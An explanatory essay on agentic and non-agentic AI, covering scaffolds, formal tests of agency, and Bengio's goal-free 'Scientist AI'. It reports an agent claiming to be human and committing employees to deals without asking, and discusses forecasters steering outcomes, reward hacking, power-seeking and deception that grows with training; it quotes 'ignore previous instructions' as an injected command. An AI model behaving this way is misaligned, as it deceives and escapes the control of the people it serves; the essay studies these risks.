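# Agentic and non-agentic AI, and whether agents are being adopted faster than their safety can be assured

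## From answering questions to taking actions

An agentic AI system, or agent, pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and taking actions that affect something outside itself. It may send messages, run code or spend money, often with little human direction between steps. A non-agentic system returns a prediction or an answer and leaves any action to people. It is not built or trained to bring about an outcome. For example, a program that predicts a protein's shape is non-agentic, while one that takes a bug report, edits the software, runs the tests and tries again until they pass is an agent.

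Most of the agents now in dispute run on language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. When ChatGPT launched in late 2022, it did little except reply to users. Three years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, listed agents as a distinct type of general-purpose AI and described them as increasingly capable but still prone to basic errors. AI researchers disagree about whether developers should be building such systems at all, and part of the disagreement is about how the systems work.

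### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It consists of layers of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, when the output is wrong. Engineers do not write rules for what the finished network should do. The network receives text as tokens, which are numbers standing for words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this hundreds of times for a long answer.

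Training begins with imitation learning, in which the model learns to reproduce examples from a vast stock of mostly human writing. Suppose a training text reads "the doctor prescribed antibiotics", and after the first three words the model gives "antibiotics" a probability of 60%. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, about 0.51. Training adjusts the model's weights slightly to raise the probability; at 90%, the penalty would be only 0.11. Over many such corrections, the model learns grammar, facts and patterns of reasoning, because these help it predict the next word. It also learns how people write when they are trying to get something they want.

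Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model produces whole outputs, and a person, another model or an automatic test scores them. The training procedure then makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Outputs are judged by what they achieve rather than by how closely they match what a person wrote, as in imitation learning, so code that passes its tests is rewarded even if it looks odd. Training can therefore find solutions that nobody demonstrated, but it also reinforces unwanted behaviour that scores well. Reinforcement learning is part of what developers call post-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during use, rather than from larger models alone.

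### How software turns a model into an agent

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to take an action such as ordering a box of bandages. The scaffold is ordinary software that feeds the model observations, carries out the actions it chooses and then calls it again. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the part that runs this cycle a "harness" and keeps "scaffold" for additions such as tools and memory, while other writers more simply use "scaffold" for the whole apparatus. According to that paper, an agent differs from a single prompt or a fixed workflow because it acts, observes the outcome and repeats.

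In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) details one such loop, the one that runs Codex CLI, the company's programming agent, on a user's own computer. The scaffold first sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, a list of available tools, the rules on permissions and a note of which folder is open. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and sends it all back. The cycle ends when a reply contains no tool request. By then the model may have made hundreds of requests. The main product is often the altered code on the user's computer, and the final message does little more than report that the work is finished.

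In Codex, each call to the model is self-contained. The growing transcript serves as memory, and the scaffold replaces it with a condensed version when it becomes too long. The limits on action also lie largely outside the model. Codex runs its own command tool inside a sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network, but Bolin points out that the sandbox does not cover tools that users connect from elsewhere. Those tools have to enforce their own guardrails (checks that block harmful actions). An agent's affordances (the actions open to it) therefore depend on how it is configured, and two agents with the same model can differ greatly in what they can do.

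The design is common. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compared the source code of 13 coding agents and found that seven use a plain sequence of thought, action and observation as their main control structure. Several of the others run a similar cycle within stages of a larger workflow.

The easiest way to test a model's safety is to ask it what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that the answers are poor evidence about an agent built on that model. Inside a scaffold, the model receives longer and more complex inputs than questionnaire items, and its outputs, interactions with the environment and internal processing may differ too. Inferring the agent's behavior from the model's answers requires assuming that none of these differences matters, which the paper argues is a strong and unsubstantiated assumption.

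### One clinic, two systems

A nurse at a small clinic might paste its stock spreadsheet into a chatbot and ask which medicines are running short. The chatbot replies that the clinic has only 12 boxes left of amoxicillin, a common antibiotic, and usually uses 30 a week. The nurse glances at the shelf, decides this is right and phones a supplier. Only the nurse's actions affect the clinic's money and medicines.

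Now suppose the clinic connects the same model to its stock records, its email and its bank account, and gives it a standing instruction to keep the clinic supplied. A run might go as follows:

1. The agent reads the stock records and finds the 12 boxes of amoxicillin.
2. It writes to two suppliers to ask for prices and delivery dates.
3. It reads their replies. One offers a low price in ten days, the other a higher price tomorrow.
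4. It orders 60 boxes from the faster supplier and pays.
5. The next day it checks the delivery record, sees that only 40 boxes arrived and writes to the supplier about the other 20.

The agent decided for itself to put speed before price and to buy two weeks' worth, because the instruction specified only the outcome. This freedom saves the nurse an afternoon, but it also gives mistakes larger consequences. If a colleague forgot to log yesterday's delivery, the nurse can see the full shelf and ignore the chatbot's wrong answer, whereas the agent buys 60 boxes that the clinic does not need.

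Small error rates also add up over a long run. If each of 20 steps has a 99% chance of going right, independently of the rest, the whole run has about an 82% chance of being free of errors (0.99^20), so nearly one run in five contains a mistake. This estimate is crude, because an agent that reads the results of its actions can catch some of its own errors, as with the missing boxes, and because a mistake may waste one email or lose several thousand pounds. Still, accumulated errors help explain why a model good enough to advise the clinic may make too many mistakes to run its purchasing.

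The clinic could also choose an arrangement in between. It could require the pharmacist to approve each payment, which lowers the agent's autonomy (how far it acts without human approval or correction), or it could withhold access to the bank account. Removing the scaffold stops the system from acting, but the chatbot that remains may not be non-agentic in the full sense. If reinforcement learning rewarded it for pleasing its users, training has already pushed it towards bringing about a particular outcome.

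### What agents already do without a person

The clinic is invented, but developers have built something similar. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. *Project Vend*, by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes its instructions, which told the model to make a profit by stocking products bought from wholesalers and warned that a balance below zero meant bankruptcy. Its tools included web search, notes and a channel for talking to customers. The agent chose the goods, set the prices and managed the inventory, while people from Andon Labs did the physical handling, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*.

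The agent in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) found suppliers quickly, even for unusual requests, but it lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent for the job, though it saw ways to fix most of the failures. The model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, so the losses are weak evidence of what agents can do today. The more lasting result is that a company could give a model a goal and a budget and leave it to deal with customers who were trying to cheat it.

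In a later experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents handled both sides of the bargaining. Acting for employees, they posted goods for sale in an office messaging channel, made offers and closed deals. Once trading began, nobody intervened, and the agents did not ask the employees for approval, even during a bidding war. The company ran the market four times, and employees actually exchanged the goods in one of the runs. The stakes were low in this small market among colleagues, but the agents committed employees to deals with other people, and the employees learned of those commitments only afterward.

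According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, all AI systems make mistakes, but agents act autonomously, so people have less opportunity to step in before a failure does harm.

### Bengio's claim at Davos

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, he told Business Insider that AI for science and medicine "is not agentic", and that the catastrophic scenarios people fear from very advanced AI all require agents (*An AI 'godfather' is raising a red flag over AI agents*, 24 January 2025). One example raised in the discussion at Davos was protein folding. Google DeepMind became known in biology for a system that predicts protein structures and does nothing else.

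Bengio made a similar argument elsewhere that winter and spring. In a CNBC podcast recorded at Davos, and reposted in Newsio's *'Dangerous proposition': Top scientists warn of out-of-control AI* (2025), he distinguished understanding the world from using that understanding to achieve goals, and said the danger lay in the second. He told a conference in Montréal that "all of these scenarios come because we build machines that are agents", according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio warns of "catastrophic risks" of agentic AI*.

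If what people want from AI does not need agents, and the worst outcomes do, then giving up general agents would remove most of the danger while losing few of the benefits. Both halves of this claim have to hold, and neither is obvious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies AlphaFold 3, a successor to the protein-folding system, as a predictor, but it lists AlphaEvolve, which writes and tests algorithms, and The AI Scientist-v2, which runs experiments and drafts papers, as agents. So by 2026 it was too sweeping to say that AI for science "is not agentic", although the existence of research agents does not show that any particular discovery needed one.

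The part of Bengio's claim about danger also needs narrowing. The same survey reports that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. A system that only answers questions could give that help, with a malicious person supplying the goal. Bengio also warned in Montréal that a few states with the most powerful AI might concentrate economic power, a danger that does not obviously depend on agents either. His claim is most plausible if limited to loss of control, where the AI system itself works against the people in charge of it.

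Bengio also left room for agents. In 2025 he already spoke of using non-agentic systems to keep agentic ones in check, and a year later he told Pomeroy and Whiting, in *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio on why AI can behave unpredictably*, that in the long run he expects AI that acts in the world under "a kind of internal inhibition". He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk, that the foundation would be a non-agentic predictor that reinforcement learning has not shaped. His position has changed mostly in emphasis since Davos, and he still wants a system without goals that people can trust to come before any system that acts.

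Bengio and his critics disagree about what agency is and whether it is itself the source of the danger, whether organisations are adopting agents faster than anyone can produce assurance, and whether the benefits in fields such as medicine and climate really depend on agents. Assurance here means evidence good enough to justify calling a system safe for a stated use. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should stop racing to build general agents and instead build "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts without goals of its own. Others reply that people want work done and not just advice about it, so useful AI will be agentic whatever researchers recommend. A third camp would permit agents but match their autonomy and the actions available to them to the evidence that they are safe.

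## What makes an AI system agentic

AI researchers have no accepted definition of an agent. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) therefore used a loose set of properties to decide which systems in use at the end of 2024 counted as agentic. It lists 67 systems and leaves out many customer-service products that are also called agents.

The definition of "agent" affects the argument over whether to build agents at all. A rule against building them would be absurd if thermostats counted as agents, and it might cover no AI if only beings with conscious intentions did.

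### Rational agents and the intentional stance

The standard definition in economics and computer science comes from decision theory, the study of choice. A rational agent has beliefs, which are probabilities, and preferences, which are numbers called utilities attached to outcomes. It picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability given that action, added up:

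EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Suppose the clinic's purchasing agent values having amoxicillin on the shelf at 100 and running out at 0. Ordering from the cheap supplier gives a 60% chance of staying in stock, so its expected utility is 60. Ordering from the fast supplier raises the chance to 95%, but its higher price subtracts 10. That leaves an expected utility of 85, so a rational agent orders from the fast supplier.

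Bengio and colleagues argue that real systems can still be called agents even though they maximise utility only approximately. They add that a rational agent need only act *as though* it had beliefs and preferences. By that standard almost anything is an agent, because almost any behaviour maximises some utility function. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) cites research on inferring goals from behaviour, which showed that a utility function that scores every outcome at zero is consistent with whatever a system does.

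The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two ways of predicting a thing's behaviour. The intentional stance treats it as if it were a rational agent with beliefs and desires, while the physical stance works from its make-up and the laws of physics. The test is which stance works better. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's cases. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a curve, but saying that it "wants to reach the ground" does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. The paper's example of a game-playing computer is the AlphaGo network that proposes moves in the board game Go. The network merely reacts to the position on the board, yet "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

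### Testing whether a goal explains the behaviour

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They call anything that is not an agent a device, meaning something best described by a rule that turns inputs into outputs. The test runs as follows:

1. Record what the system observes and what it does at each step.
2. Work out how probable that behaviour would be if the system were a device, averaging over the possible rules. Call the result M_d.
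3. Work out how probable it would be if the system were an agent that usually takes the best action towards some goal, averaging over the possible goals. Call the result M_g.
4. Starting from even odds, apply Bayes' rule: P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

One experiment compared two explanations for how a triangle moved around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The agent explanation was that the triangle was trying to reach one of the balloons. The device explanation was that it followed a rule that chose the next move from the last move and the contents of the square ahead. There are roughly 10^14 such rules. When the triangle went round in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was much more likely. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured an agent by about 940 to 1. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps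 to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, because hardly any simple rule would have taken it there.

The test classified wall-following as the behaviour of a device, although an onlooker might say that the triangle wanted to avoid walls. This result depends partly on the list of goals. If the list had included "stay beside a wall", the test might have classified the triangle as an agent. The test has also rarely been tried on realistic systems. Xu and Rivera (2024) point out in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that Orseau and colleagues ran it only in small grids of this kind.

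*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two deeper objections. First, if a system makes only a single yes-or-no choice, the description of its behaviour is already too short for naming a goal to shorten it. Second, the test is based only on what the system actually does, so behaviour that serves a goal by chance can count as purposeful. For example, if a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, "it wants to stop the water" fits everything the rock has ever done.

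### Testing whether the system would adapt

Kenton and colleagues therefore define an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. The rock would not change shape if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

In their worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse gets the cheese 70% of the time if it chooses right (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and 30% of the time if it chooses left.

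The experimenter first lists the variables: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism behind it: the mouse's decision rule for its choice, the slipperiness of the ice for its position, and the usual place of the cheese for whether it gets the cheese. The experimenter then changes one mechanism at a time, over enough trials for the mouse to learn of the change, and checks whether the decision rule changes too. If the cheese moves so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, a mouse that wants cheese starts going left, while a clockwork mouse built to turn right keeps doing so.

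A further step separates what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. The experimenter breaks the link between position and cheese, perhaps by handing out cheese at random. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. The procedure labels the choice as a decision and the cheese as the utility, and a system that contains both is an agent. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method finds the right labels, but the proof assumes, among other things, that agents choose optimally after every change, which real mice and real software do not do.

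Kenton and colleagues do not count a thermostat alone as an agent, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. They do count the thermostat together with its designers, who would have built it differently had they known about the change. By the same reasoning, they say that a policy learned by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once training has stopped, but the training process that produced it is.

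This verdict doesn't fit agents built on language models well. Their weights are fixed during use, but the transcript they work from changes. A coding agent whose usual test command stops working can read the error message and try another command, with no retraining. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on the definition of Kenton and colleagues and call this contextual adaptation, to distinguish it from adaptation that changes the system's parameters.

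### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Both tests sort systems into kinds, though Orseau and colleagues attach a probability. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead give a quantity. In words, it is how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For a single decision with n options, where o is what the system observes, the formula is:

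MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π [ log π_β(d | o) − log (1/n) ]

where π_β(d | o) is proportional to exp( β × E[U | d, o] )

Here π is the system's actual policy, d is the option it chooses and U is the utility function under examination. The comparison policy π_β favours options with higher expected utility, more strongly as β rises, and the observer picks the β that best predicts the system's choices. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. For a series of decisions, MEG is the sum of the terms.

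A mouse that always goes right, where the cheese is more likely to be, scores log 1 − log ½, or about 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. If it goes right 80% of the time, it scores about 0.19. If it moves at random, it scores zero, because the cheese does not help predict the mouse's moves.

MacDermott and colleagues designed their measure to fix a weakness in the test of Kenton and colleagues, who never define what makes a variable a mechanism. The same situation can be drawn with or without mechanisms, and the test identifies an agent in only one of the two drawings. MacDermott and colleagues also object that the test is theoretical and could not be applied in practice. Their own measure does not need mechanisms, but it no longer separates a hungry mouse from the clockwork mouse that always turns right. If the cheese is usually on the right, the clockwork mouse also scores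 0.69, and the experimenter still has to move the cheese to tell the two apart.

### Agency by degree

Researchers concerned with products and policy mostly do without formal tests and treat agency as a set of properties, each a matter of degree. Casper and colleagues took their four properties from Chan and others (2023). These are underspecification (the system can reach a goal without precise instructions on how), directness of impact (its actions affect the world with little or no human mediation), goal-directedness (it acts as if pursuing an objective) and long-term planning. The clinic's purchasing agent has all four. The chatbot that answers questions about the same stock has no direct impact, because the nurse makes the phone call.

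*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes agents by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is how far a system can perceive and change its environment, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle. A self-driving car might score high on efficacy and low on generality. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) tries to separate agency from intelligence. It grades how rigidly a system holds its preferences, how far it proceeds without asking for clarification, and how persistently it pursues a goal after its first approach fails.

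Autonomy has a scale of its own. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the role left to the user. In the clinic they would look roughly like this:

1. Operator: the nurse directs the work and calls on the agent for particular steps.
2. Collaborator: the nurse and the agent share the planning and the ordering.
3. Consultant: the agent takes the lead but asks the nurse for advice and preferences.
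4. Approver: the agent comes to the nurse only for consent, for instance before a large payment.
5. Observer: the nurse can watch and can switch the agent off, but otherwise has no part in the work.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. A developer can run a highly capable model at level 1 or a weak one at level 5.

Bengio and colleagues offer the account most closely tied to the dispute over whether to build agents. Adapting earlier work by the AI researchers David Krueger and Max Tegmark, they describe three pillars of agency, all matters of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be highly intelligent but has no affordances because they cannot move. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others, all else being equal. Intelligence is the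 ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. A system with all three is agentic, and Bengio and colleagues claim that removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control.

Goal-directedness is the hardest of the three to pin down. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a classifier, a program that sorts things into classes. Suppose a classifier reads chest X-rays and reports the probability of pneumonia. Developers normally train it with the same logarithmic penalty used to train language models, which is lowest when the program reports the true frequency. If 30% of X-rays of a certain kind come from patients with pneumonia, the best answer is 30%. If the developers count each pneumonia case twice, the best answer becomes (2 × 0.3) / (2 × 0.3 + 0.7), or about 46%. Bengio and colleagues say that the ordinary classifier is not goal-directed, because its answers follow from the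 observations alone, and that the reweighted one has a preference.

Calling this a goal seems odd, since engineers routinely reweight classes, often because missing an illness is worse than a false alarm, and nobody expects an X-ray program to resist being switched off. But the pillars come in degrees, and the program has almost no affordances. The example is more useful as a warning about predictions, because the 46% figure no longer estimates how often such patients have pneumonia, and it will push a doctor who takes it at face value towards treatment.

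Graded accounts leave open where agency starts. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) describes an answer by Bommarito and others that sets two thresholds. To have minimal agency, a system needs a goal, perception and the ability to act. To be fully agentic, it must also, among other things, repeat the cycle of perceiving and acting, and adapt its behaviour to feedback.

### Six systems compared

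The table below applies four of these accounts to six systems. Orseau and colleagues discuss thermostats and a game-playing network, Kenton and colleagues discuss thermostats and trained policies, and Bengio and colleagues discuss chess programs and language models. The other entries are inferences from the definitions, and some are arguable.

| System | Does a goal explain it better than a rule? | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? | Three pillars | Chan's four properties |
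|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Borderline | Not alone; yes together with its designers | A thin preference, one or two actions, almost no intelligence | Direct impact and a simple goal, no planning |
| Protein-structure predictor | Unclear | Not alone; arguably yes if training counts | Narrow intelligence, no preference if trained purely for accuracy | Almost none |
| Chess program | Yes: "it wants to win" | A fixed network, no; a search program given new rules, yes | Prefers winning, but can only make moves and knows only chess | A goal and planning, no impact beyond the board |
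| Language model trained only on text | Weakly: its apparent goal changes with the prompt | Only through what the prompt tells it | Broad intelligence, no preference of its own | Few |
| Chatbot tuned on human ratings | Partly: "it tries to please" | Within a conversation, to some extent; yes if training counts | Broad intelligence and a preference, but it can only write text | Some, with a person between it and the world |
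| Coding agent | Yes: "it is trying to pass the tests" | Often, by reading the results of its actions | All three | All four |

All the accounts agree on the coding agent. They disagree about simple systems with a purpose, such as the thermostat, and, more importantly, about the protein predictor. The predictor might pass for an agent on the reasoning that Orseau and colleagues apply to the Go network, because "it tries to give the right shape" is a much shorter description than a list of its weights. A defender of the device view can answer that "it computes the shape" is just as short. The test of Kenton and colleagues might also count the predictor as an agent, because training would have produced a different predictor if the developers had scored its answers differently. The predictor is most clearly non-agentic under the pillars, because it does not prefer any state of the world, and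 this is the sense in which Bengio calls such systems non-agentic.

A tuned chatbot like the clinic's is neither an agent nor fully non-agentic. Casper and colleagues excluded products that were not meaningfully more agentic than ChatGPT-4o. That was a sensible way to keep their list short, but it doesn't help determine whether such a chatbot has preferences.

### Whether agency belongs to the model or the system

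A language model and a coding agent can share the same weights, so many researchers conclude that agency is a property of the whole system. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that agency appears only in behaviour organised around an aim, including waiting and deliberately doing nothing, and that the agent is not the model, the tools, the memory or the planner. Casper and colleagues likewise included systems in their index but not bare models.

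Miehling and colleagues go further and argue that several agents working together with people can have abilities, and a kind of collective agency, that none of them has alone. If that is right, testing models one at a time will underestimate the risks. Yet they also attribute some agency to a language model on its own, giving it a modest score for each of three components: generating actions towards an objective, modelling the outcomes of those actions, and adapting when the outcomes change.

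The three pillars can come from different parts of a system. The scaffold supplies most of the affordances, the model supplies most of the intelligence, and either can supply goal-directedness. Bengio and colleagues say that a model trained only to reproduce human text has no goals of its own, but that software can use it in a goal-directed way by putting goals into the prompt and asking what a person with those goals would write next. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback typically make the model itself goal-directed.

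Deleting the prompt removes a goal that was only in the prompt, but if training put a preference into the weights, it remains in every product that uses the model, including those whose makers don't know about it. Claims that "the model is not an agent" therefore don't rule out preferences learned in training.

### Whether agency depends on the observer

Abel and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that a system is an agent only relative to a reference frame, meaning a set of choices an observer makes before examining the system. They take four conditions for agency from the literature and argue that each requires such a choice.

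An agent must first be an individual, with a boundary between it and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may be part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on what the person is doing. An agent must also be the source of its own actions. According to Abel and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues concede that their answer to whether a system meets this condition depends on which variables the modeller includes. An agent must have a goal, but a broken thermostat that always gives 20 degrees also fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees", so the observer needs a principle for ruling out trivial goals. Finally, an agent must adapt. A chess program that answers each position with a fixed move is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change of rule does.

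Others have reached similar conclusions in different ways. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical treatment of Dennett's idea, doubts that agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle, because a system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many different ways. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is similarly sceptical of attempts to measure goals, including MacDermott and colleagues' measure.

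The argument is probably right about the concept, but its implications are easy to overstate. Abel and colleagues describe their case as purely philosophical and leave both a formal definition of a frame and a proof for later work. More importantly, a judgment that is relative to a frame need not be arbitrary. Speed is also relative to a frame, and traffic police measure it against the road. Once two observers agree on a boundary, a set of variables and a list of goals worth considering, they can run the same experiment and find that one of them is wrong. Someone worried about losing control of an AI system has good reason to draw the boundary around everything the developer can switch off, and to count the outcomes people would want to prevent as goals.

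So frame-dependence does not refute Bengio's claim, but it does mean that a developer who certifies a system as non-agentic has to say which boundary and which goals the certificate covers. Inspecting the system cannot establish once and for all that it is non-agentic.

### Agency in philosophy and in industry

In philosophy, agency usually means something more demanding. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) gives the standard definition as the capacity to act intentionally, which many philosophers explain by the agent's mental states. A woman opens a window because she wants fresh air and believes that opening it will let some in. Philosophers disagree about whether software could have such wants and beliefs, and about whether agency requires consciousness. Some avoid the dispute by defining agency without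 reference to mental states. Leonard Dung, for example, describes an "agency profile" that includes goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality.

Industry uses the word far more loosely. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, quote a popular definition of AI agents as "Autonomous software programs that perform specific tasks", which would include much software from the 1990s. The same source reserves "agentic AI" for several agents working together, and Ranisch and Salloch follow a similar convention. Others, including Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, use "agentic" for a position on a scale. Their example of an agentic system is GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that watches a developer's work and generates or changes code. Casper and colleagues, however, excluded programs that only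 propose solutions to coding requests, judging their range of tasks too narrow.

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, suggests a more useful distinction for engineers, between executing a policy and generating one. An automated trading system may run for months without supervision, but it follows a strategy that analysts wrote beforehand. A language-model agent receives a goal in ordinary words and devises a new course of action to reach it. Older autonomous software raised fewer of today's concerns because its developers had at least specified what it would do. On this view, even a spacecraft that has operated alone for years, following prepared contingency plans, lacks the feature that makes today's agents new.

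The formal tests assess whether a system favours certain outcomes and changes its behaviour to reach them, which it could do without having mental states. Bengio's warning about AI with goals is a claim about this kind of behaviour, so the objection that machines do not really want anything does not address his argument.

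## The case for building AI without goals

Scientist AI is Bengio's design for a system that could become highly intelligent without preferring one outcome to another. The name refers to an idealised scientist who works out how the world behaves and has no stake in the answer. Bengio and colleagues set out the idea in 2025, and that June he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal, to build it. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* puts its initial funding at $30 million. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* gives $40 million, which may be the same sum in Canadian dollars.

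### Understanding without acting

The argument starts from the difficulty of giving a machine a goal. Nobody can list everything that people would find unacceptable, so every instruction leaves gaps, and a capable agent can exploit them as a tax lawyer exploits loopholes. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from good instructions, if that goal produced the right behaviour in every training example. Bengio and colleagues add that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to keep itself running and to gather power. They admit that nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, and they treat this uncertainty as a reason for precaution because the possible harm is extreme. They note that biologists have applied the same principle to experiments that give pathogens new abilities.

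Developers could make agents safer by narrowing what they know, what they can do or how far ahead they can plan. Bengio and colleagues mention all three measures, but they mainly propose building AI without goals. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes this as a plan to limit two of the three pillars of agency, affordances and goal-directedness, while pursuing the third, intelligence. If removing any one pillar would prevent most kinds of loss of control, limiting two leaves some margin for error.

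Bengio and colleagues foresee three uses for a Scientist AI. It could help researchers find explanations and choose experiments. It could check the actions an agent proposes and block the dangerous ones. It could also help people build still more intelligent AI, a task Bengio and colleagues think is especially dangerous to attempt with agents.

Much of choosing an experiment is prediction rather than action. If one theory of a disease predicts that 90% of treated mice will recover and a rival theory predicts 10%, a trial will tell the theories apart, but not if both predict 50%. A system that can predict the result under each theory can therefore provide most of the information needed to choose a trial, and a person can run it.

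### Recording who said what

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) change the text before training so that the system doesn't pick up human aims along with human language. In this step, which they call contextualization, software enters direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems into the dataset as facts. It enters everything else as a "communication act", a record that somebody said something, together with the source, place and date.

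One of its examples is a page on which the Flat Earth Society states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The dataset records as true only that the society wrote this. It leaves open whether the claim itself is true, and the system should give the claim a tiny probability because it conflicts with almost everything else in the data. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* treats a respectable claim the same way, recording a forecast that global temperatures will rise by at least 1.5°C by 2035 as something a named source said.

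The same step also handles wishes and commands. If a character in a novel begs a doctor not to let her die, the system has to explain the sentence as evidence about the character and the author, rather than learn to produce it. The words "ignore previous instructions" on a web page become a record that the page contained them. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give some protection against hidden commands, though not against an attacker who can corrupt the sorting software or much of the data.

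Most text outside mathematics and science consists of claims, so the system might see too few plain facts about history or politics to learn what a factual question means, and might answer by reporting what people usually say. To address this objection, Bengio and colleagues would require the system, during training, to consider "X is true" as one possible explanation whenever a record shows that somebody claimed X. They expect the system to favor true statements because one fact can explain many records. If a compound is toxic, that fact explains a laboratory's report, a doctor's warning and a manufacturer's recall.

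They present this as an assumption to test. The assumption looks weakest where people agree for reasons unrelated to the truth, since a popular rumour can also explain many records at once.

### Weighing the evidence

The next component is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a question and some context and returns a probability. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability of a statement given all the evidence. The calculation begins with a prior, a set of initial probabilities that favours simple explanations, and then uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards explanations that fit the data.

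Suppose 10% of compounds of a certain type lower blood pressure, and a laboratory reports that a new one does. If laboratories report an effect 80% of the time when it is real and 20% when it is not, the report multiplies the odds by four, from 1:9 to 4:9. The probability rises from 10% to about 31%. A second, independent report raises it to 64%. A newspaper story that repeats the first report should not change the probability, which is one practical reason for recording who said what.

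Nobody can compute the exact posterior for every possible statement, so the Predictor approximates it. It can answer immediately, or it can use a second component, the Explainer, which proposes statements that bear on the question, such as the steps of a proof or a possible cause of a disease. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements and averages over several sets of them. Auditors can read the statements to see what an answer is based on.

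Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the kinds of explanation it can represent, and never on the effects the answers will have. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, but more computing power should bring it closer to the exact posterior, because the training penalty reaches zero only there. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues present this as an advantage of a Scientist AI, which should become safer as it becomes more capable. They contrast this with evidence that current systems become more prone to deception with more training.

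### Training that ignores consequences

An accurate forecaster can still steer the world, even with honest data and an honest target. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line. If the Predictor publishes a forecast between 25% and 75% for a step to the right, that becomes the actual chance. The Predictor could therefore forecast 75% whenever the marker is below 5 and 25% whenever it is above. The marker would drift to 5 and stay near it, and every forecast would be correct.

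Rewarding the Predictor for the accuracy of its published forecasts would make matters worse. Under the logarithmic penalty used to train language models, a correct forecast of 75% receives an average penalty of 0.56, while a correct forecast of 50% receives 0.69. Training would therefore favour Predictors that push the marker one way or the other, because pushing it makes it easier to predict.

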